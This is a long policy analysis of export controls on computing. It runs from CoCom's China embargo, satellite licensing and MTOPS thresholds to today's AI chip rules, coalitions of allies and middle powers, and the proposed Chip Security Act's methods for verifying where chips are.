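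The unanimity rule probably made the break sharper. Because Washington could block any change to the China list, an impatient ally had to either accept the list or ignore it. Britain nevertheless stayed in CoCom and kept the Soviet-level controls on China, and the committee lasted another 37 years. An ally unhappy with today's chip controls might likewise drop the ones that hurt it most and keep the rest. Washington might first notice lax customer checks or a growing number of exceptions, well before any minister announced a change.

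The United States kept its total embargo for 14 more years. President Eisenhower said on 5 June 1957 that he saw little advantage in maintaining the differential, according to the editors' notes to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957). American businesspeople asked for a review of the embargo but failed because of opposition from hostile officials and the China lobby, according to the historian Kailai Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*. CIA analysts thought China could buy virtually everything America made from other suppliers. They estimated that the embargo mainly denied China about $75 million a year in export earnings and remittances, when its trade with non-communist countries was worth nearly $1 billion.

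### From rival to favoured customer

President Nixon lifted the total embargo on 14 April 1971 as part of his opening to China. In the late 1960s, CoCom had introduced a second China differential, covering 42 items, to slow China's nuclear weapons programme. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) traces how CoCom's members dismantled it. They abolished the China Committee in January 1972, and by March 1975 computers were the only item left in the differential.

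American firms now had their own reason to want looser rules. In March 1972 the State Department concluded that the differential hurt the United States more than its allies, because the embargo blocked the most sophisticated American products but allowed less advanced ones from other countries. Any performance limit puts the maker of the most advanced products at this disadvantage, and Nvidia is in that position today.

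The members also found ways to sell computers under conditions. In September 1975 US officials refused to let the American firm Burroughs sell China a powerful general-purpose computer, which would have needed on-site inspections that Beijing would not accept. A French subsidiary of another American firm wanted to sell China a similarly sophisticated machine, the Cyber 172, for offshore oil exploration. France pressed for approval, and the United States agreed in October 1976, after the seller had arranged to keep a technician on site for 18 months, though the technician would not have unrestricted access to the computer. The machine reached China in September 1979.

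US relations with the Soviet Union were deteriorating before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and American officials had begun to treat China more generously. After the invasion, Washington proposed that CoCom do the same, and by April 1980 the members had broadly agreed. CoCom, which had once applied its harshest list to China, now favoured China over the Soviet Union. According to the National Academies, CoCom approved faster handling of exceptions for China in 1985. That December it adopted preferential licensing for 27 categories of goods.

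Some officials considered that the friendship might not last. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), written for Congress, warned of "great uncertainty over China's future course". Two years later, Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. That October, CoCom cancelled its plans for further relaxation but left China's existing preferences in place. China lost most of its relative advantage in June 1990 because CoCom relaxed its controls on everyone else.

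CoCom's lists, weekly meetings and national licensing offices all remained useful as China went from enemy to partner, so the same apparatus could serve opposite political purposes. But each large change of direction needed the members' consent, so CoCom was only partly workable in the sense used here. Exceptions gave it some flexibility between those changes.

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet threat had gone and its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps common lists, but no member can veto another's sale. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that a government must tell the others within 60 days of refusing a licence for certain sensitive goods. Another member may then sell the same goods to the same customer. Wassenaar has no official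 target country and places few obligations on its members, so a change in relations with China gives them little reason to leave.

### Satellites and the return of Congress

The licensing of American commercial satellites for launch in China was a purely American control. In September 1988 President Reagan approved a plan to let Chinese rockets launch them. Congress suspended the necessary export licences after Tiananmen, but it let the president waive the suspension in the national interest. *China* (Rennack, 2003) describes this as the easiest such standard to meet. In 1991 President Bush used the waiver for two projects that would launch from China, one of them for Australia, but refused to let American parts go into a Chinese satellite, the Dong Fang Hong (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1991).

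In 1996 the Clinton administration moved satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department (Congressional Research Service, *China*, 1999). The State Department licenses arms, and its rules don't allow it to consider commercial interests. The Commerce Department licenses civilian goods with military uses and can consider what foreign competitors sell.

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made satellite failed, as Milbank's *ITAR Reform* recounts. Allegations followed that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China in the course of such launches. Congress investigated, and in 1998 it ordered that licensing of satellite exports return to the State Department from 15 March 1999. Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to a $32 million civil penalty in early 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

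The launches were only part of the reason. Lamb (2019) describes three simultaneous disputes: between advocates of engaging China and those of containing it, between the State and Commerce departments, and between congressional Republicans and President Clinton. In each dispute, one side stood to gain from opposing satellite exports.

The 1998 law also took away the president's authority to move satellites off the arms list. Satellites became the only civilian goods with military uses that a statute required the government to treat as arms, even when the buyer was an ally. Congress gave the authority back in January 2013, and new rules in May 2014 moved control of many commercial satellites to the Commerce Department. Congress kept the ban on exports to China (Wolf 2014, *Space Export Controls Update*). For about 15 years, restrictions that arose from a dispute about Chinese rockets had also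 applied to satellite sales to friendly countries.

How much this cost American makers is uncertain. Under the State Department's rules, even one controlled American part gave the US government a say over where a foreign satellite could go, so foreign makers had good reason to look for parts elsewhere. One estimate put the lost business at up to $20 billion after 1999. The Office of Space Commercialization's *General Policy Issues* raised the concern that the burden fell disproportionately on companies lower in the supply chain.

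Much of the evidence on cost came from the industry, which wanted the rule changed. Market share can also fall because foreign competitors improve or demand shifts, and those effects are hard to separate from the rule's. BIS surveyed the industry in detail for its *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), but published the results a year after Congress changed the law. Supporters of strict controls could also accept a large cost estimate and still think the security gain justified it, though that argument is much stronger for satellites going to China than for those going to Australia.

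For chip controls, whether a statute includes a waiver may matter more than whether there is a statute at all. The Tiananmen sanctions were written into law with a waiver, which presidents used to approve satellite launches as relations recovered. The 1998 satellite law had no comparable provision. Congress may want to leave a waiver out of its pending chip bills, but it would then probably need to pass another law when circumstances change.

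### The computer limit that kept rising

US regulators measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set limit to countries such as China and Russia.

| Year set or announced | Limit for civilian customers (MTOPS) | Limit for military customers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
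| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The performance limit in US computer export controls rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The limit rose mainly because computers got faster. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers performed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), so the 1996 limit for civilian customers would have applied to many ordinary office machines.

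The limit on computer exports kept rising despite political opposition. On 25 May 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a damning report on China's acquisition of American technology, including computers. Two months later, the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the limit again. Congress had required advance notice of such changes, but this delayed them by months at most.

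The last step in the table had a weaker technical justification. The Bush administration said that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, capable of about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO checked with the ten companies the administration had named and found that only Unisys was making them. In 2001 the Commerce Department had received only 16 licence applications for machines at or above the old limit, and it approved all but one. Defence officials told GAO that the administration had based the new limit on the market and on what it thought it could control. The State Department replied that buyers could link smaller machines together anyway, although a Defense Department analysis had found that such clusters did not match a single powerful computer.

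A fixed threshold can therefore erode because ordinary machines overtake it, or because companies persuade officials that ordinary machines soon will. The January 2026 decision to consider sales of the H200 looks more like the second case, since chips that powerful had not become ordinary and Chinese firms were not yet making equivalents in quantity.

The export control threshold was easier to change than MTOPS, the unit used to measure computer performance. By 2002 officials and companies agreed that MTOPS was out of date, but Congress had written it into law in the late 1990s, and Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that replacing it would require changing the statute. A law that defines AI chips by today's measures could become outdated and hard to change in the same way, especially if designers find ways to get more useful work out of a chip without raising its score on those measures.

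The United States also departed from its partners' policy on computers. It raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other Wassenaar members' limit remained at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. State Department officials warned that this could make later agreements harder. Wassenaar adopted the higher figure in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security updated its control list to match a year later, according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Dutch and Japanese officials may remember the American increase when Washington asks them to maintain their export controls on chipmaking equipment.

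### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

The biggest difference between the earlier embargoes and today's controls on AI chips is the number of alternative suppliers. In 1957 China had many alternatives to American products, and by the 1970s Japan, Britain and France all had computer industries looking for customers. AI chips have no such range of suppliers. Most allies could abandon the controls with little effect, but losing Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation would weaken them much more than Britain's break did in 1957. The foreign direct product rule also gives Washington more power over foreign firms than it had in CoCom.

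One Cyber 172 was enough to process data from an oil survey, and a single fast computer could help a weapons designer. Frontier AI, by contrast, needs huge numbers of chips, so a few smuggled machines do less damage, and regulators can limit totals as well as individual products. The rule of November 2026 sets such a limit for data centres. But a fixed total also becomes outdated as chips improve. A limit equal to 760 H200s would equal only 76 chips that were ten times as powerful. Eventually ordinary data centres would exceed it, and their owners would ask BIS to raise it.

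Whether that erosion is harmful depends on what the controls are for. The computer limits were meant to prevent certain military uses, some of which needed only a fixed amount of computing. A 2001 US Energy Department report, cited by GAO, judged that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers. Once such machines were on general sale, the limit could no longer prevent that use. If chip controls are meant to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, Washington can raise the threshold over time and still preserve a gap, provided American firms always have better chips. The computer precedent is much more discouraging for controls meant to keep a specific dangerous capability out of reach, because developers may learn to achieve the same capability with less compute.

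China's position has also changed. In 1975 the CIA judged China's computers to be about as effective as American ones from ten years earlier, and in the 1950s China's best leverage was the coal and iron ore it could sell to Japan. It now has a large chip industry, and its mineral exports give it much more leverage. If an American government now kept a total embargo for 14 years after its allies had eased theirs, as Eisenhower and his successors did, it would lose far more than they did.

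## Chip access for allies and coalitions of middle powers

American aid helped keep allies compliant with CoCom's export controls in its first years. Access to AI chips could do the same today, because almost any country that wants a large data centre needs American chips. Some proposals would use that access to hold together an American-led coalition. Others would have middle powers organise without the United States, in case its supplies and promises do not last.

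### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most systematic attempt to build an American-led coalition. Its top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Denmark, whose companies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil, were in the middle tier.

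Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Its government could double this cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips a year did not count towards the cap, so it would hardly have affected universities and hospitals.

Companies that wanted bigger data centres could apply to become *validated end users*. BIS would approve them in advance instead of examining every shipment, provided they met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and checks on customers. Approved companies from top-tier countries had to keep at least three quarters of their AI compute in those countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These percentages would have kept most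 frontier training in countries that the US government trusted, whoever paid for the data centres.

The ranking offended governments whose help Washington wanted. It put ten European Union members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one, although they share a single market.

### Bargains in place of tiers

BIS stopped enforcing the rule after four months and promised a replacement, but did not say clearly what it would look like. Morrison Foerster describes lasting confusion about which parts of the old rule were still valid. Meanwhile, the administration negotiated with countries one at a time.

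The Gulf states came first. Within days Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus that would run on American chips. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large and to tighten its rules against chips leaking to other countries. Saudi Arabia sought chips for Humain, its new state-backed AI company. The Commerce Department did not authorise the purchases until November 2025, when it allowed Humain and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

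Deals like these suit rich countries. If the Abu Dhabi campus is filled with chips, the UAE will have many times its old middle-tier allowance, while a country with less to invest may get less than the rule would have given it. The Gulf states still depend on licences, which Washington can grant one batch at a time.

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government gives the groups it selects financial and diplomatic support. The programme aims to win foreign customers before Huawei does, whereas the Diffusion Rule had treated chips abroad mainly as a risk. A ministry that runs on a complete American package will find it harder to switch suppliers than one that bought only the chips.

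Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to a club. In a non-binding declaration, its members say they will cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed at the launch, Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India followed in February. Membership marks a country as a trusted partner but does not guarantee it chips, as Singapore discovered eleven months later.

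### Why the controls need the Netherlands and Japan

The United States depends on its allies for chipmaking equipment as much as they depend on it for chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes much of the equipment that coats silicon wafers and develops the printed pattern. When the United States restricted its own equipment makers' sales to China in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy many comparable machines from Dutch and Japanese firms.

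The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in September it extended its controls to some older-generation machines.

The United States could try to force the Netherlands to cooperate, since ASML's machines contain American parts. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls. Coercion would be hard to sustain. Chip factories need spare parts and visiting engineers for years after a machine arrives, so a reluctant Dutch government could weaken the controls by allowing more servicing, without repealing them.

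The Dutch have seen how quickly American policy can change. On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS introduced the affiliates rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen whose Chinese parent was on the Entity List. The government cited bad management, though the rule also threatened the company. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers ran short of simple chips. By mid-November, Washington had suspended the affiliates rule as part of its truce with Beijing, and the Dutch had suspended their order against Nexperia.

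### A chips treaty and a joint project

The arrangements made since 2025 are mostly about trade and supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that would use chip access to make frontier AI safer.

One proposal is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add records of who holds the chips, random audits and security features on the chips. In the last stage, the agreement would back up the agency's monitoring.

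Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list. Having so few suppliers would make the agreement easier to enforce against importers, but it would do little to restrain the main exporter, because nobody can withhold American chips from the United States.

The other proposal is a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at a few highly secure sites. It would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Allies might also join because of the cost, since by 2030 the largest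 training run could need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Belfield accepts that the case for the project becomes much weaker if more compute stops producing better models or if developers learn to train them across many scattered sites.

A partner in such a project could lose its stake over an unrelated dispute. Turkey helped pay for and build the American-led F-35 fighter until 2019, when Washington expelled it from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and received no aircraft. An AI partnership could lower that risk by giving each partner a copy of the finished models and some of the computing on its own soil. But thieves would then have more places to steal the models from, and security is one of the main reasons for having a joint project.

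### Greenland and the five added countries

All these American-led designs need allies to accept a ranking made in Washington. They also assume that allies trust the supply to continue and have no good alternative supplier.

The Greenland dispute damaged that trust, though it didn't stop any chip shipments. All eight countries that Trump threatened with tariffs in January 2026 had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule a year earlier. The threat concerned ordinary trade, but Danish officials now know that being favored under one American policy doesn't protect their country under another.

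The November 2026 rule is a better test because it was about chips. It extended the BIS licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, all of which had been in the middle tier. The list has little to do with alliances, since the United States has designated both Thailand and Brazil as major non-NATO allies.

Singapore tried to regain its standing. Its government called the country a "trusted international business hub" in a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then offered to help American officials check how companies use their chips, as Singapore had done in June 2025 when BIS inspected Megaspeed (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore and the United States agreed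 to work on "trusted access" to American technology. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1 per cent of the chips in actual use (Tham, 2026), so it has more at stake than its own data centres.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country had 117 approved projects and had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Two weeks later, Malaysia asked Washington which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Washington was counting on Malaysia to help police the trade, but Johari told parliament that the authorities were struggling because they had no proper records of the customers (The News International,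 *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on Malaysia's cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but refused to put similar limits on companies from China or anywhere else. The condition comes from continuing negotiations and is separate from the licence requirement. Anwar said "We have no other choice" but to accept it if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry. Malaysia may therefore stop going along with Washington when it finds an alternative.

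Brazil is already looking for alternatives to US chips. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that the government began by studying the effects of the US chip restrictions. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stressed that the restrictions are not an embargo, but that Washington could now refuse chips for a planned federal supercomputer. The Brazilian Report, in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), found no explanation of why Brazil was on the list, and suspects the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. On 3 December, Machado da Costa (2026), in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*, reported that Serpro, the federal government's IT company, had finished testing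 Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it.

Brazil was already dealing with both China and the United States, so the American rule probably just gave it one more reason to keep two suppliers. In August it had divided its AI supercomputer projects between the two countries, according to La República's *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA* (2026) reported that the plan was worth 2.5 billion reais and included a partnership with a large Chinese company.

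It is less clear what Thailand and Indonesia will do. Washington and Beijing may also both seek them as AI partners, since CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) described Southeast Asia in September as a growing focus of both governments' search.

The assumption that allies have no alternative to US chips therefore holds for frontier training but is doubtful for ordinary government computing. Huawei's best chips are several times weaker than Nvidia's, and China needs most of them at home, but a state IT company can manage with weaker chips. If Chinese output grows as strongly as it does in half of Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, Huawei will also have far more chips to sell.

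### Coalitions without Washington

Franklin (2026), writing soon after the Greenland dispute, saw an opportunity for Britain and the European Union. China had good reason to distrust them while they sided with the United States on most economic and military matters, but it might be more willing to listen if they had some distance from Washington. Franklin suggested that middle powers could require every developer operating in their territory to disclose its safety practices and report incidents, whatever its home government thinks. They could also set up high-level arrangements in which all sides prepare for AI incidents and agree on warning signs that call for a change of course.

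Mandatory rules can work without China's trust if they govern a market that developers want to be in. The European Union has such a market, and its AI Act already regulates frontier models. But companies can withhold their models, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new one out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Washington can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. A coalition that regulates American developers therefore risks having its chip supply drawn into the dispute.

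Franklin also takes up the objection that influence over China achieves little if American developers carry on regardless. Franklin argues that if China accepted safeguards, safety-minded Americans could show that caution need not mean losing, and a later administration might join rules that other countries had already adopted. This argument relies on several hopeful assumptions, as Franklin more or less admits. Franklin also expected profit and power to crowd out cooperation between Trump and Beijing, but by September the two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel without a European go-between.

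Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, proposes a more technical role for middle powers. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, even with complete access, so regulators have to rely on tests, audits and documentation, much as drug regulators approve medicines without knowing every mechanism. This gives influence to whoever runs audits that others trust. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims, so a "technological swing state" with real expertise and ties to both countries could certify systems or translate between the two sets of rules. Tran describes how such states, including South Korea, Singapore and India, delay commitments or align with a great power on only some matters. Anwar's different answers for American and Chinese companies look like the second tactic, though the aim was investment.

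Singapore's recent experience shows how hard certification would be. It lets BIS inspect companies on its territory, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt its neutrality, and Washington has just listed it as a diversion risk. A certifier would also need access to models, and their owners can refuse to grant it. The role seems more plausible for answering narrow questions that both rivals want answered, such as who is renting a particular data centre.

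Middle powers could also pool money for their own compute, as Europe has started to do. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany partly funded by the EU, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a thousandth of what Belfield expects the largest training run to need by 2030. Machines on this scale can support science and respectable models, but a coalition would have to spend far more to compete at the frontier.

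### How quickly suppliers could cut them off

These coalitions are meant for an alliance split, which is also when they are most likely to lose American supplies. How quickly the loss would affect them depends on what they buy.

Chips already in a German data centre would keep working after an embargo, though they would age and the owner could not easily add more. But cloud services can stop in a day, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 70 per cent of the European cloud market. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The report still alarmed European officials, because their offices run on the same software.

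Access to a proprietary AI model is just as easy to withdraw, but a government that has downloaded an open model can keep it. Tran cites a lag of five to twelve months between open models and the best proprietary ones. That delay is tolerable for most public services, but much less so for a safety regulator that has to understand the newest systems.

The November rule may increase the dependence on cloud services. A Malaysian data-centre operator may have to wait for a licence while an exempt American competitor nearby does not, which gives local customers a reason to rent from the American company. Huawei is an alternative supplier, but relying on it means depending on China. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export rules.

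### If the alliance recovers

A friendlier American administration would weaken the case for keeping a distance from Washington. Finance ministers would ask why they should pay for European compute when American suppliers looked safe again, and China would again have reason to regard Britain and the EU as American partners. Franklin's diplomatic role would shrink. The mandatory rules would remain in force because they are domestic law, and a new administration could accept them without the embarrassment of backing down.

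A transatlantic reconciliation would affect swing states in Asia less, because their position depends on the rivalry between the United States and China, which it would not end. Direct cooperation between the two rivals would affect these states more. It could make them unnecessary as messengers, though two governments that had agreed on limits might still want a third to verify compliance.

### The two designs compared

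| Question | Coalition led by the United States | Coalition of middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation does it need? | BIS and American chip firms for supply; Dutch and Japanese licensing offices for equipment; local officials and data centres for daily checks | Members' parliaments, mostly once; American suppliers continuously; both rivals for any mediation |
| Who can stop it alone, and how fast? | Washington can halt new supplies within days; The Hague or Tokyo can weaken the equipment controls over months | Washington can quickly halt new chips and cloud services; either rival can reject a mediator at once; no outsider can repeal members' laws |
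| What remains when a sponsor leaves? | Delivered chips and secure buildings, but customer records only if members kept their own | Laws, trained regulators, public supercomputers and downloaded models |
| Can it serve the opposite purpose? | Yes: a licence that secures an ally's supply can also withhold it | Mostly: the same audits and rules can apply to American, Chinese or local developers |

A breakdown between the United States and China would suit the American-led coalition best, since Washington would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation more and the allies would have fewer alternatives. Middle powers dealing with both sides would be under pressure to choose one. If the two countries engaged instead, the coalition could still supply its members, but would find it harder to explain why Brazilian buyers need permission for chips that Chinese companies may buy under licence.

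If the alliance split, the American-led coalition would still be workable only for the countries that the United States still favoured. Regulation by middle powers would be workable in all three reversals if their coalition had a large market and could withstand retaliation. Joint computing centres would keep running for some years on the chips they already had. Certification is the least secure of the middle-power proposals because it needs two rivals to trust the same third party, and either could stop trusting it.

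The members of an American-led coalition could prepare for a split fairly cheaply by keeping their own records of who imports chips and where the chips are. Malaysia had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips into Malaysia. If the two governments fell out, Malaysian officials would not know where the chips were, so they could not enforce the American rule or write a sensible one of their own.

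## Tracking where AI chips are

Malaysia's records of AI chips have gaps after the sale, when a chip may pass through several companies before anyone installs it. *Location verification* is a technical way to check where a chip is during that time. The US Congress may soon require it, or a simpler substitute, for advanced AI chips sent abroad, because smugglers keep getting them into China.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

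Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI Arms Race".

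*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a revised text proposed in June, would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods of tracking chips. Auditors could visit a data centre periodically and count the chips. A company could instead attest at intervals that it still had them all, but it would normally have to be American, or the subsidiary of an American company, and show that it controlled the chips continuously, including during repair and disposal. Or the chip could exchange signals with a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known location, which would work out how far away the chip could be. Commerce could also accept other methods that gave "significant confidence" that nobody had diverted the chip.

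The department could set different requirements for different regions and customers. For example, a Japanese buyer might only have to arrange attestations, while a Malaysian buyer might have to install tracking software. Attestation would be easiest for the big American cloud companies, which already run their own data centres abroad.

An owner who knows when an audit is coming could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" visits when it should call for random or short-notice ones, as nuclear inspectors use. BIS would also have too few staff to keep visiting data centres around the world, so companies would have to do most of the checking. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expects the bill to add work for about ten full-time employees at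 BIS, at a cost of $12 million by 2031.

The deadlines are generous. If the June text became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have until about July 2027 to recommend methods to Congress and until September to propose rules. The basic requirement would have to be in place by December 2027. Commerce would then have another year to finish assessing stronger methods and up to two more to impose them, so the process could run to the end of 2030. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that drafters had extended this to a year by July 2025.

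The bill is not yet law. The merged defence bill that may carry it could come out within days, according to Faisal.

### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

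Foster is an interested party, but he is also a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and other evidence supports his claim. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported that independent experts agreed with him that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop".

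In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 1 December 2026, two days before Huang's Senate hearing, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require certain foreign cloud providers to use it. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them. This requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking is infeasible.

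The opponents have a stronger case about hostile users. Alphabet controls its own data centres, and a cloud provider that wants more Nvidia chips has good reason to run the software honestly, but a smuggler has physical access to the chip and nothing to gain from honesty. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location methods can be brittle, that nobody has tested them at scale, and that cheats can easily fool methods that rely on the device's own report or on the layout of the network.

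Trade associations want the system validated globally before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls that a Catch-22, since nobody can validate it globally without deploying it. Under the June text, Commerce could avoid this problem by starting with one region and finding out what fails there.

### How timing a signal limits a chip's location

The tracking method that is hardest to spoof relies on the speed of light. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, as saying it would show which country a chip is in.

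1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server uses the matching public key to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and notes how long the exchange took.
4. The server turns half of the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

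Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives a valid reply 8 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 800 kilometres, because the signal had to travel both ways. Kuala Lumpur is within that range, at a little over 300 kilometres. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, but it could be anywhere in Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia or a good part of Sumatra.

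Someone trying to cheat can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't send the reply early, because it must contain a signature on a number that the chip has to receive first. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is close to the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. The June text partly allows for this by giving owners reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before anyone has to report a failure.

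The calculation also assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio waves in air cover nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could answer from up to 1,200 kilometres away in the same 8 milliseconds. A careful operator would base the calculation on the higher speed, which still excludes Hainan in this example, but by a smaller margin.

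This works only if there is a server near enough to each chip. Fuzhou, in China, is about 250 kilometres from Taipei. To rule out Fuzhou, a server in Taipei would have to receive the chip's reply within 2.5 milliseconds, assuming signals travel no faster than they do in fibre. Indirect cable routes and slow equipment could use up much of that time. Using several servers helps, because the chip has to be within range of every server that gets a fast reply. Someone also has to guard the servers, because a smuggler who secretly moved one to Shenzhen could make chips there appear to be near the server's recorded location.

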